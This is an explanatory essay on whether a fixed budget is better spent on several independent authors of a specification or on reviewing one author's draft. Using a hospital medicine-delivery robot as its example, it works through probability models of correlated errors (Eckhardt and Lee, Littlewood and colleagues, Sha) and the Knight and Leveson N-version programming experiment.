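# Several independent specifications or one carefully reviewed specification

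## The choice between more authors and more review

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Engineers have long written specifications for software, and developers of AI systems now write them as objectives that define what behaviour counts as success. A system can satisfy a mistaken specification perfectly and still do harm. An organisation with a fixed budget can guard against such mistakes by paying several people or teams to write the specification independently and then using the differences between the results. Alternatively, it can pay one author and spend the rest on reviewers, who search the text for errors. Software engineers have argued over much the same choice for programs since the late 1970s, mostly under the name N-version programming.

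### A delivery robot on the night ward

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might have an objective made up of about a hundred requirements, each of which can be right or wrong on its own. One is "do not enter a ward while patients sleep", and another is "bring urgent medicine within ten minutes". Any nurse would agree to either. But if a doctor orders an urgent antibiotic for a patient on a ward where people are asleep, the robot cannot satisfy both, and the author never wrote down which takes priority. The robot may wait at the door until morning or go in and wake the patients, depending on incidental details of its software.

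The error is easy to make because each sentence looks right on its own. Researchers who write rules for care robots run into the same problem. Many use a notation called SLEEC (for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"), in which a rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless something else holds". *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, calls the night-ward problem a situational conflict, meaning that some possible situation triggers a rule and leads to a clash. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports one that the tool found in the rules for a patient-monitoring system. One rule had the system track a patient's vital signs outdoors. Another stopped the tracking once the patient's new consent profile took effect. If the new consent arrived during an outing,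 the controller could neither continue nor stop, and it blocked.

Authors can fix this by writing an explicit exception, but they get exceptions wrong too. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule for an assistive robot that must call emergency support when it finds a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. Read literally, the rule forbids the call for someone who is unconscious. The revised rule limits the exception to people who are responsive. Exceptions can also nest. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a healthcare robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but it still opens them if the undressed user is also highly distressed. In a hundred requirements with exceptions like these, authors could easily miss one.

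### Two ways to spend the same money

Suppose the hospital can pay for three specifications. It could have three authors each write the hundred requirements independently. This comparison slightly favors the three authors, because it ignores the cost of combining their results. Alternatively, the hospital could have one author write the requirements and spend the other two thirds of the money on reviewing them. Reviewers might walk through a night shift hour by hour, run a conflict checker, or ask the night nurses what they would want.

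Comparing three authors with one unreviewed author would not show whether more authors are better than more review. Bishop (1995) made the same point about programs in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, noting that testing several versions side by side may improve them, but that a single version would also improve if the same resources went into testing and analysing it.

### What to do with three specifications

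The simplest course is to vote, keeping for each requirement whatever two of the three authors wrote. Two authors are too few because, as Avizienis (1990) noted for programs in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a pair can reveal a disagreement but cannot produce a majority. Voting takes little effort and requires no judgement. It removes a mistake that only one author made, but keeps one that two authors share.

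Voting can also go wrong when no author has made a mistake. All three authors might notice the night-ward conflict but solve it differently. One might let the robot enter quietly with its lights dimmed, another might have it stop at the door and call a nurse, and the third might have it hand the job to a human porter. Each plan works, but in a line-by-line vote each loses two to one, so the combined specification contains no way of getting the medicine to the patient. Bishop described the same problem in railway signalling, where voting on each signal separately is not enough and the system must settle on one consistent set.

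The hospital can compare the three texts instead of voting, and have people investigate and resolve every disagreement. Suppose two authors overlooked the conflict and the third wrote an exception for urgent medicine. A vote would delete the exception, but a comparison would bring it to the head nurse, who would see at once why it is there. A vote can therefore give the wrong result when two authors share an error, while a comparison fails outright only if all three make the same error or the people resolving the disagreement choose badly.

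*RENESIS* (2026) relies on this difference. It describes software for designing electronic circuits in which a reference program and a port of it must agree to the last bit, and any divergence stops the work. The classical objection to N-version programming is that versions make correlated errors. The paper argues that this objection does not carry over because the programs do not vote. The objection is much weaker here, but it still applies because both programs can agree on a wrong answer. The paper acknowledges this, and the software's developers added checks that do not compare the two programs.

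A third option is to keep every constraint that any author wrote. This protects well against forgetting. If only one author thought of "never block a fire door", that constraint stays, whereas a vote would have dropped it. The Canadian CANDU nuclear reactor design is a precedent. Bishop reports that two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, and either one can stop the reactor without a vote.

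But a reactor has a safe state to fall back on, and the delivery robot doesn't, because standing still with an urgent antibiotic is a failure. For the night ward, one author wrote "stay out unless the medicine is urgent" and the other two wrote a plain "stay out". If every constraint is kept, the stricter ban applies, and the only author who saw the problem has no effect on the result. *LEGOS-SLEEC* calls a set of rules overly restrictive when no system can carry out the desired behaviour while respecting all of them. Pooling three authors' prohibitions can easily produce such a set.

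### N-version programming

Voting came to software from hardware. Engineers had long run two, three or four identical computers side by side so that if a component broke in one, the others could compensate. This does not protect against programming mistakes because, as Avizienis pointed out in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance*, copying a program also copies its faults. Each version therefore needs its own authors.

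The idea predates electronic computers. In 1834, the science writer Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate human computers carry out the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Three years later, Charles Babbage similarly proposed arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways for his calculating engine, preparing a set of cards for each, and trusting the results if they agreed. Powell, Arlat and colleagues credit the modern form to work in the 1970s by Elmendorf, Randell, Avizienis and Chen.

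Algirdas Avizienis began his project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". In 1977 he and Liming Chen published what became the standard definition of N-version programming, in which two or more individuals or groups each write a functionally equivalent program from the same initial specification, without interacting over the work. All the versions then run on each input, and a decision procedure checks their outputs for a consensus, usually the answer that most of them give.

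By the 1990s, the rules for keeping teams apart had become elaborate. As Avizienis describes them, teams worked in widely separated offices, used different machines, and could not discuss technical matters with one another. They sent questions to a coordinating team, which replied either to the team that had asked or to all the teams. The rules were meant to prevent what he called "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake reaches several versions, such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a faulty shared compiler.

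Whether isolation would make the faults differ was a guess, and Chen and Avizienis presented it as one. They called it the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach that independent work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. (John Knight and Nancy Leveson later tested a stricter version of the idea and found that their versions did not fail independently.)

The early case for N versions was also about money, since paying for more authors would partly replace paying for review. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Avizienis's 1984 suggestion that by combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, the usual testing and checking before release, "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability". In 1990 Avizienis still thought that less spending on verification, faster release and competition among small suppliers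 might offset the higher initial cost.

The method's cost put developers off. *Jas* (2026) and *RENESIS* both give it as the reason developers largely abandoned the method, though "abandoned" is too strong, since Bishop lists Airbus flight controls, railway signalling and reactor protection among its uses. Both papers add that AI has changed the economics. *Jas* describes a single developer who produced versions of one program across five programming languages and interface frameworks, with AI doing most of the mechanical work. Extra authors are now far cheaper than when the argument began, but the lower cost does not make their errors differ.

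### How specifying differs from programming

In N-version programming, every team works from the same finished specification. Avizienis called that document the "hard core" of the approach because its ambiguities and omissions push otherwise independent teams towards related faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that programmers with the same training or reference books tend to misread an unclear passage in the same way. Better voting makes the system follow the specification more faithfully, including its mistakes, and Bishop warned of "high conformity to the wrong specification".

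Having several authors write the specification itself directly addresses this weakness. Avizienis proposed that two authors or teams write specifications independently, in two formal languages, and test them by comparing one with the other. He expected this to make specifications more dependable than existing methods could. Bishop was less enthusiastic. He wrote that two specifications might not be equivalent, and that in practice a project would use one good method unless somebody could show that they were. This objection is serious for programming teams who need a single definition of their task, but it matters less if the second specification exists only to expose disagreements and the organisation discards it after settling them.

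Results about programs do not transfer directly to objectives, mainly because an objective often has no correct answer to test against. Experimenters who study programs can check each version against a "golden" program that they trust. The hospital has only the wishes of doctors, nurses and patients, who may never have considered what should happen at three in the morning. Agreement between authors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case from a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate checks used the same table of constants, so they could not disagree about a satellite's status, however wrong the table was. Only a second pass, which went back to the catalogue's own definitions, revealed the errors. For the robot, the equivalent is asking the people on the ward. Three authors who all work from one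 short brief by the hospital's management are somewhat better off than those two checks, because they can read the brief differently, but they may all miss the conflict if the brief never mentions nights.

A flight computer must choose an output at once, with nobody to ask, so it needs an automatic rule such as a vote. When two drafts of a robot's objective disagree, people can discuss the difference for a week, because the robot is not running yet. Disappointing results from voting are therefore only weak evidence that comparing drafts would also disappoint.

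Disagreement between specifications is also a less reliable sign of error than disagreement between programs, because two specifications can both be acceptable and still be incompatible. In Bishop's railway example, when two trains approach, the system may hold either one and let the other pass, but every part of it must make the same choice. Entering the ward quietly and calling a nurse to the door are likewise both acceptable but incompatible, so someone has to examine the difference even though neither author has made a mistake. Finding the differences also takes work. A machine can compare the outputs that programs give for the same input, whereas a requirement that fills one line in one author's draft may be spread over three in another's.

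### Error rate, error correlation and miss rate

An author's error rate is the chance of getting a given requirement wrong. An author with an error rate of 5% will, on average, get five of the robot's hundred requirements wrong. A shared error is the same mistake made by several authors on the same requirement, as when two of them forget the night exception. If authors get the same requirement wrong in different ways, comparing their specifications will still reveal a problem.

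Error correlation measures how far two authors' errors fall on the same requirements. Suppose a specification has 100 requirements and each author gets 5% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the correlation is 0, and when one author gets a requirement wrong, the chance that the other does too is still 5%. They would then share about one error in every four specifications. At a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to a little over half, and they would share between two and three errors per specification on average. At a correlation of 1, they always err together and share all five errors.

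The corresponding number for review is the miss rate, the share of existing errors that an entire review fails to find, however many people take part. If one author wrote the robot's specification with five errors and the reviewers caught three, the miss rate is 40% and two errors remain when the robot goes into service. To be the better choice for the same money, three authors who compare their drafts would have to leave fewer than two errors.

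## What probability models say about shared errors and a fixed budget

The value of an extra author depends on how often authors working in isolation make the same mistake. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this happens more often than it would if their errors were independent. For example, if each author gets one requirement in ten wrong, independent errors would lead two authors to both be wrong about a given requirement one time in a hundred, and the expected rate is higher than that.

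### Why isolated authors make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, of NASA's Langley Research Center, modeled programs and the inputs they receive. The same algebra applies to specifications if requirements take the place of inputs. Some requirements are harder than others, so each has a difficulty, θ, the chance that a randomly chosen author gets it wrong. θ might be close to zero for "return to the charger when the battery is low" and above a half for the conflict between sleeping patients and urgent medicine.

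The argument has four steps:

1. Pick a requirement and an author at random. The chance of an error is the average difficulty, E[θ], where E stands for an average over all the requirements. This is the error rate, p.
2. Now keep the requirement fixed and pick two authors independently. Each gets it wrong with probability θ, so both do with probability θ².
3. Average over all the requirements. The chance that both authors err on a random requirement is E[θ²].
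4. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values spread. So E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

If two authors erred independently, they would both err with probability p². The variance is added to this, and because it is never negative, they err together at least as often as they would if their errors were independent. The two rates are equal only if every requirement is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

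Authors can be independent on every single requirement (step 2) and still not be independent overall, because one author's error is evidence about the requirement. If we know only that the first author got a requirement wrong, it is probably one of the hard ones, and the second author probably struggled with it too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. When chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

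The excess can be far larger than that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails on 0.58% of runs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of runs, but because difficulty varies between inputs, both fail on 0.37%. The second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures, whereas it would remove nearly all of them if the programs failed independently.

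The same quantities give the error correlation between two authors: ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1−p)]. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Together, p and ρ determine how often two authors both err, but they are not enough to determine how often a vote among three authors fails. That also depends on how often all three err, which can differ between two sets of requirements with the same p and ρ.

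### Ten hard requirements out of a hundred

Suppose that 90 of the robot's hundred requirements are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 10 are hard, with θ = 0.55. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10, so one author makes ten errors on average. The probability that two authors both err on a randomly chosen requirement is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, more than three times the 0.01 expected under independence. The correlation between the two authors' errors is 0.25.

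A two-out-of-three vote gives the wrong answer on a requirement when at least two authors get it wrong. That happens with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which again has to be averaged over the requirements.

| Outcome | Errors per 100 requirements, difficulty varies | Errors per 100 requirements, authors independent |
|---|---|---|
| One author is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Two out of two are wrong | 3.25 | 1 |
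| At least two out of three are wrong (the vote fails) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Three out of three are wrong | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The vote removes only about a third of the errors, and all of the improvement comes from the easy requirements, where errors fall from 4.5 to about 0.65. On the hard ones, errors rise slightly, from 5.5 to 5.75, because a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single author when most people would get the requirement wrong.

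Adding authors helps only up to a point. Five authors would leave 6.0 errors and seven would leave 6.1. With an unlimited number of authors, the vote would be right on every easy requirement and wrong on every hard one, leaving ten errors, as many as one author makes. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where the best number of versions was seven.

They also proved that voting lowers the failure rate on average if no input has a difficulty above 0.5. This condition isn't necessary, since voting helps in the hospital's case despite the ten hard requirements. They also described a case where every program works except on a small set of inputs, on which 60% of programmers go wrong. Every added version then makes the voted system worse. They called this example "perhaps highly unlikely", which seems fair for programs, because a programmer whose code fails on some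 input has a chance of finding out by running it. This is less safe to assume for specifications, because an author who forgets the night ward gets no error message, and most authors could plausibly forget it.

Voting also falls short of what independence predicts in a milder example from Eckhardt and Lee. On about 99% of inputs no programmer makes an error, and on any of the rest at most one in ten does. Five voting versions reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, while assuming independence predicts a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, not the five predicted under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distributions in their examples because nobody had measured any.

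The model counts two authors as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways. Eckhardt and Lee chose this because they assumed that nobody could step in after a disagreement. People at the hospital can step in, so the 3.25 errors in the table are the most that comparing two authors' drafts would miss.

Bishop models voting by counting whole versions instead of inputs, with p as the chance that a version contains no faults. Three versions are sure to mask every fault if at least two of them are fault-free, and the chance of that is p²(3−2p). At p = 0.5 this equals the chance that a single version is fault-free. It rises to 84% at p = 0.75 and 97% at p = 0.9. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 6 of the 27 programs were fault-free, which is 22%, and the formula gives a triple a 12.6% chance of having at least two fault-free programs.

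Bishop's formula assumes that any two faulty versions share a fault. He calls this pessimistic, and for a long specification it is much too pessimistic. An author in the hospital example would get all hundred requirements right about three times in a million. Under the formula, three authors would have practically no chance of succeeding, even though their vote removes a third of the errors. The formula makes more sense when applied to one requirement at a time. An author gets the requirement right with probability 1−θ, and substituting that for p gives a failure probability of 3θ² − 2θ³, the same as before.

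Bishop also considers a pair of versions that triggers a safe shutdown whenever the two disagree. The pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, which has probability (1−p)², so its risk can be as little as a third of the triple's. Two authors who compare drafts are in much the same position, but a disagreement leads to a meeting instead of a shutdown. This is why, in the hospital example, two authors who compare drafts leave 3.25 errors, while three who vote leave 6.4.

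### Authors who find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all authors come from one population, so a requirement that is hard for one author is hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. In their model, an organisation can give its authors different methods. At the hospital, one author might walk through a night shift hour by hour, and another might list every person the robot could meet and what each one needs. Each requirement then has two difficulties, θ_A for the first method and θ_B for the second. The chance that both authors err is E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

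The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same requirements tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the requirements that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, two authors using different methods err on the same requirement less often than if their errors were independent. Suppose each method has ten hard requirements, with the same difficulties as before, but the two sets don't overlap. Two authors, one using each method, then share 0.75 errors per hundred requirements instead of 3.25. A vote among three methods, each with its own ten hard requirements, leaves about 2.2 errors instead of 6.4.

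Real methods are unlikely to divide the difficulties so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues write that negative covariance may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", since nobody could currently justify assuming it in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson programs, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. Their weaker claim, that different teams and methods will always differ at least slightly in what they find hard, is easier to accept. Even if the covariance is positive, a pair built with two different methods does at least as well on average as a pair built with just one of them, chosen by a coin toss.

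But the second method also has to be good. If it produces many more errors overall, enough of them can coincide with the first author's few errors that two authors using the better method would do better. Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case where two mediocre but very different methods beat any pair that includes the best one. To choose well between these options, managers would need detailed knowledge of where each method fails, which they seldom have.

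Using different methods can even increase errors in a two-out-of-three vote. If authors A and B always miss one requirement, B and C another, and A and C a third, each author makes two errors but the vote makes three, because two of the three authors are wrong on each requirement. If all three had used the same method and missed the same two requirements, the vote would have made only two errors. Comparing the three drafts in the first case would reveal all three errors. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in such a vote.

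Both models also assume that the authors are perfectly isolated. Salako and Strigini (2013) dropped this assumption in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* and found that strict isolation is not always best. For example, one of the hospital's authors might ask whether the rules for sleeping patients apply in emergencies, and the project manager might send the answer to everyone. This removes a likely error from every draft if the answer is correct, but introduces the same error into all of them if it is wrong.

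The hospital example shows how this trade-off can work. Suppose the manager answers a question about each of the ten hard requirements. A right answer makes the requirement easy for everyone, but a wrong one misleads everyone. If the manager is wrong one time in ten, two authors both err on about 10% of the hard requirements instead of 30%. Their errors on those requirements are more correlated, since when one author errs the other does so 71% of the time, up from 55%. The hospital is still better off because there are far fewer errors. In this example, sending out the answers reduces shared errors as long as the manager is wrong less than about 30% of the time.

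### Splitting the budget three ways

None of these models includes a price. Sha (2001) examined how complexity, reliability and the resources available for development are related, and asked whether diversity really makes software more robust. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Lui Sha's own, gives his model in full. It rests on three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. The slides combine the first two in one formula:

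R = exp(−kCt/E)

R is the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Doubling the effort halves the failure rate. Under the third postulate, diverse versions must split a fixed amount of effort, so each of three versions gets a third of it and fails at three times the rate. According to the slides, diversity "does not win".

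Whether it is better to spend a fixed budget on one version or split it among three depends on how reliable the single version is. If the single version gets the whole budget and fails with probability f, each of the three cheaper versions succeeds with probability r = (1−f)³. When the three fail independently, a majority vote among them succeeds with probability 3r² − 2r³.

| Chance that the single version fails | Chance that three versions at the same total cost fail |
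|---|---|
| 20% | 48% |
| 9.5% | 17% |
| 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% |

Three versions are therefore less likely to fail than one when the single version's chance of failure is below about 4%. A later edition of the University of Illinois slides uses the example of a one-year mission for a component that fails on average once in ten years. This is the 9.5% row, well above that threshold, so the single version is better. By the same formula, three versions are better for the very reliable systems that N-version programming was meant for.

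This result depends on the versions failing independently, which Eckhardt and Lee's model gives little reason to expect. The vote fails whenever the first two versions both fail. If each version fails with probability q, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability q² + ρq(1−q). In Sha's model q is close to 3f when failures are rare, so the vote fails with a probability of at least about 3ρf. Once ρ reaches a third, the vote is no better than the single version, which fails with probability f, however reliable the software is. At a correlation of 0.25, the vote's failure probability can be at most about a quarter lower than f.

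The formula's treatment of effort is also a guess, and a different one would favor the triple. If quadrupling the effort only halved the failure rate, splitting the budget would raise each version's failure rate less, and with independent failures the triple would be more reliable below about 15% instead of 4%. There is some reason to think returns diminish this way. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found were so small that each would show up only about once in 5,000 years. Additional testing of a single program ends up looking for faults like these.

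Sha proposes adding a simple second version that covers only the critical requirements and takes over when the complex one fails. For a fifteen-year mission with the same component, the formula gives the single version a 22% chance of surviving. Three versions that vote, each built with the full budget, have only a 13% chance, because most of them fail over so long a time. Adding a backup with a tenth of the complexity raises the chance to 89%, if the two versions fail independently and the switch always works. The hospital could similarly pay a second author to write only a short list of things the robot must never do. That author would cost less than one writing a full specification and would have fewer chances to make mistakes, but the list would not help with a robot that waits at the door with an antibiotic.

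### When a second author is worth the price

Sha's model compares a vote with a single version, but the hospital has to choose between comparing drafts and paying reviewers. The following rule is a simple derivation from the definitions of error rate, correlation and miss rate, not a published result.

One author gets a share p of the requirements wrong. If a second author writes a draft and people resolve every disagreement correctly, only the shared errors remain, which are a share p² + ρp(1−p). If reviewers check the first draft instead, a share pm remains, where m is the miss rate of the whole review. The second author is the better buy when

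p² + ρp(1−p) < pm,

and dividing by p and rearranging gives

ρ < (m−p) / (1−p).

A second author is like a reviewer who misses an error only by making the same one. The chance of that is p + ρ(1−p), and the rule compares it with m, the review's miss rate. When errors are rare, p hardly matters, so a second author is worthwhile roughly when the correlation ρ is below m.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

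- Both authors have the same error rate, and every error does equal harm.
- When both authors get a requirement wrong, they write the same wrong thing, so nobody notices. This counts against the second author.
- Someone notices every disagreement, and the people who resolve it always choose correctly. This counts in the second author's favour.
- The author correctly fixes every error that the reviewers find, and the review introduces no new errors.
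- The two options cost the same, including the time spent resolving disagreements.

Suppose an author costs 1, a reviewer costs 0.5, and resolving all the disagreements between drafts costs 1. Adding a second author then costs 2, the same as four reviewers. If each reviewer finds 35% of the errors independently of the others, the four miss 0.65⁴, or 18%. With an error rate of 0.10, the limit on ρ is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.09, so the second author is worth the money only if the authors' errors are nearly independent.

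| Error rate of one author | Limit on ρ if the review misses 18% | Limit on ρ if it misses 25% | Limit on ρ if it misses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | never pays | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The more accurate the authors are, the more correlated their errors can thus be before review becomes the better choice. If authors get a fifth of the requirements wrong and the review misses only 18% of errors, adding a second author is never the better choice, because even independent authors would too often get the same requirements wrong.

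### Difficulty hurts review too

In the hospital example, the correlation of 0.25 is far above the limit of 0.09, so the calculation favors four reviewers, but it assumes that difficulty affects only the authors. A reviewer who reads "do not enter a ward while patients sleep" may well miss the problem, just as the author did.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied Eckhardt and Lee's idea to the search for faults. Each fault has its own chance of escaping a given method of review. A fault that one reviewer misses is probably hard to see, so a second reviewer who works the same way will probably miss it too. Multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates, as in the 0.65⁴ calculation, therefore underestimates the chance that they all miss a fault, unless all faults are equally hard to find.

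Suppose each reviewer catches half of the easy errors and a fifth of the hard ones. The first draft contains 4.5 easy and 5.5 hard errors on average, so a reviewer finds about 34% of them, almost the same as before. Four reviewers together miss 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the easy errors and 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the hard ones. They therefore miss 25% of all errors, up from 18%, and the limit on ρ rises from 0.09 to 0.17. The actual correlation of 0.25 is still above that limit, so review still leaves fewer errors than independent specifications do, 2.5 against 3.25, but the difference is much smaller than in the first calculation.

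The two options are close enough that the cost of resolving disagreements decides which is better. If resolving them cost nothing, the money for a second author would pay for only two reviewers, who would leave 4.6 errors.

| Option | Errors left after comparing drafts | Errors left by reviewers for the same money, if resolving costs 1 | Errors left by reviewers for the same money, if resolving is free |
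|---|---|---|---|
| One extra author | 3.25 | 2.5 (four reviewers) | 4.6 (two reviewers) |
| Two extra authors | 1.7 | 1.5 (six reviewers) | 2.5 (four reviewers) |

If resolving a difference uses 0.5 units of the budget, one extra author and three reviewers result in almost the same number of errors, 3.25 and 3.4 respectively. A hospital should lean towards more authors if its head nurse can settle each difference in a minute, and towards review if each one needs a committee meeting.

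The quality of those decisions matters at least as much. In the example, exactly one of the two authors is wrong on 13.5 of the hundred requirements. If the people resolving these disagreements chose wrongly one time in ten, they would leave another 1.35 errors, for a total of 4.6. An author who got one in ten corrections wrong after a review would leave only 0.75 more, for a total of about 3.3. The same error rate adds more errors to comparison because comparison requires more decisions, including many on requirements that the first author had right.

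After four reviews of the same kind, nine tenths of the remaining errors are hard ones, so a fifth reviewer would find few. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a project should combine different methods of finding faults. Suppose three of six reviewers have the usual strengths, while the other three work differently and catch half of the hard errors but only a fifth of the easy ones. These three might be night nurses who ask what could go wrong on their ward and ignore the wording. The six would leave about 0.6 errors, compared with 1.5 for six reviewers of the usual kind and 1.7 for three authors who compare drafts. In this example, changing how some reviewers work removes more errors than any shift of money between authors and reviewers.

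A project can also write several specifications and have each one tested or reviewed, but it may lose part of the benefit. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the difficulty model to programs that improve through testing. They point out that some kinds of testing improve each version but make the versions more alike. One example is back-to-back testing, in which testers run the versions on the same inputs and compare the results. In principle, testing could also even out the difficulties until the remaining failures were independent, but Popov and Littlewood did not know under what conditions that would happen.

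### Where the numbers would have to come from

To use these results, a hospital would need to know ρ, or the requirement difficulties that determine it, before hiring anyone. Measuring those difficulties requires many authors to write the same specification independently, which no ordinary project can arrange. Littlewood and colleagues thought the model's parameters probably couldn't be estimated in practice for a new development. They valued the model because it shows that nobody can simply assume independence.

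Borrowing the numbers from an experiment is risky too. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) show why in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, using the Knight and Leveson data. Pairs with one program from each of the two universities failed together about 64 times less often than a single program failed, but about 30 times more often than independence would predict. These two ratios give different predictions when applied to another project. If both programs were a hundred times more reliable, pairs would fail together once in ten million runs according to the first ratio, and once in a billion according to the second. There is no theory for choosing which ratio should carry over, if either does.

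All the figures are also averages, but the hospital will buy one specification. Littlewood and colleagues defend diversity partly as insurance against a single version that happens to be unusually bad. In their hypothetical case, a second version only halves the average failure rate, but it makes the failure rate that 99% of systems achieve ten times better. This is a good argument against relying on one unchecked author, but it doesn't favour a second author over review. If the first author makes three times as many errors as usual, a review that misses a fixed share of errors and a second author who errs independently will both leave three times as many.

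The miss rate of a review is easier to estimate than the correlation between authors' errors. A hospital could plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Littlewood and colleagues also thought their measures for fault finding were easier to estimate statistically than the corresponding measures for multiple versions. An organisation can apply several kinds of review to one document and record which errors each finds, but estimating how often authors err together requires many versions of the same document.

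## Experiments with independent human teams

University courses can supply many versions of the same program cheaply. In the early 1980s John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had students write 27 programs from one specification. The results started a long dispute with Avizienis and his former students. In seven of the nine such experiments that Bishop lists, every team worked from the same specification. The other two used several specifications, so they are closest to the hospital's choice.

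### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Each program takes up to 100 radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers. An earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem and run into ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. Their results therefore leave out most specification errors, which are the errors that would worry the hospital.

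The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with one another. They tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted "gold" program. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

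The programs were individually reliable. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, six of them never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

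Voting still helped a great deal. In the published counts, the average failure rate of a single version was about 19 times that of a voted group of three. With independent failures, this improvement ratio would have been more than 600. The result can therefore be cited both for and against N-version programming, and Hatton later used a recalculation of these data to argue for several versions.

The same counts give an error correlation of only about 0.02 between two programs. By the rule derived for the hospital, a second author would then be worth adding unless the review missed no more than about 2% of errors, and few reviews are that good. But this correlation is between failures on inputs, and programmers can make the same mistake without their programs failing on the same inputs. Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles,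 which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but the mistake made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. A vote would therefore have masked nearly all of these failures, but comparing the four designs on paper would not have revealed the mistake, because all four shared it.

For specifications, counting shared mistakes is therefore more useful than counting shared failures. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. According to Bishop, no fault appeared in more than four. If one programmer had made the most widely shared mistake, another programmer picked at random had a 12% chance (3 in 26) of having made it too. This is encouraging for using extra authors, but the figures come from debugged programs written from a specification that others had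 already cleaned up.

The experiment cannot show whether the extra programs were worth the effort. The average student spent about 48 hours on the work, more than half of it on debugging and testing, so two additional versions took about 95 hours. Nobody spent that time reviewing a single program to see how many faults would remain. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that only one university experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, had tried to compare N-version programming with other uses of the money.

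### Why different faults caused failures on the same inputs

Many of the programs that failed together had faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realised that the faults were connected by the computation that a particular input required. For example, three radar echoes might lie almost on a straight line. Some programmers forgot that points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The cosine mistake also matters most near those angles, where cosines barely change, so an input of this kind could expose both mistakes.

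Bishop describes another mechanism, which he calls error masking. Suppose a program's output is "true" if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then has no visible effect unless all the others are false. Suppose also that the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and that each of two programs has an unrelated internal error on 10% of inputs. Each program visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.01%, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if their failures were independent, because the same inputs make both programs' errors visible.

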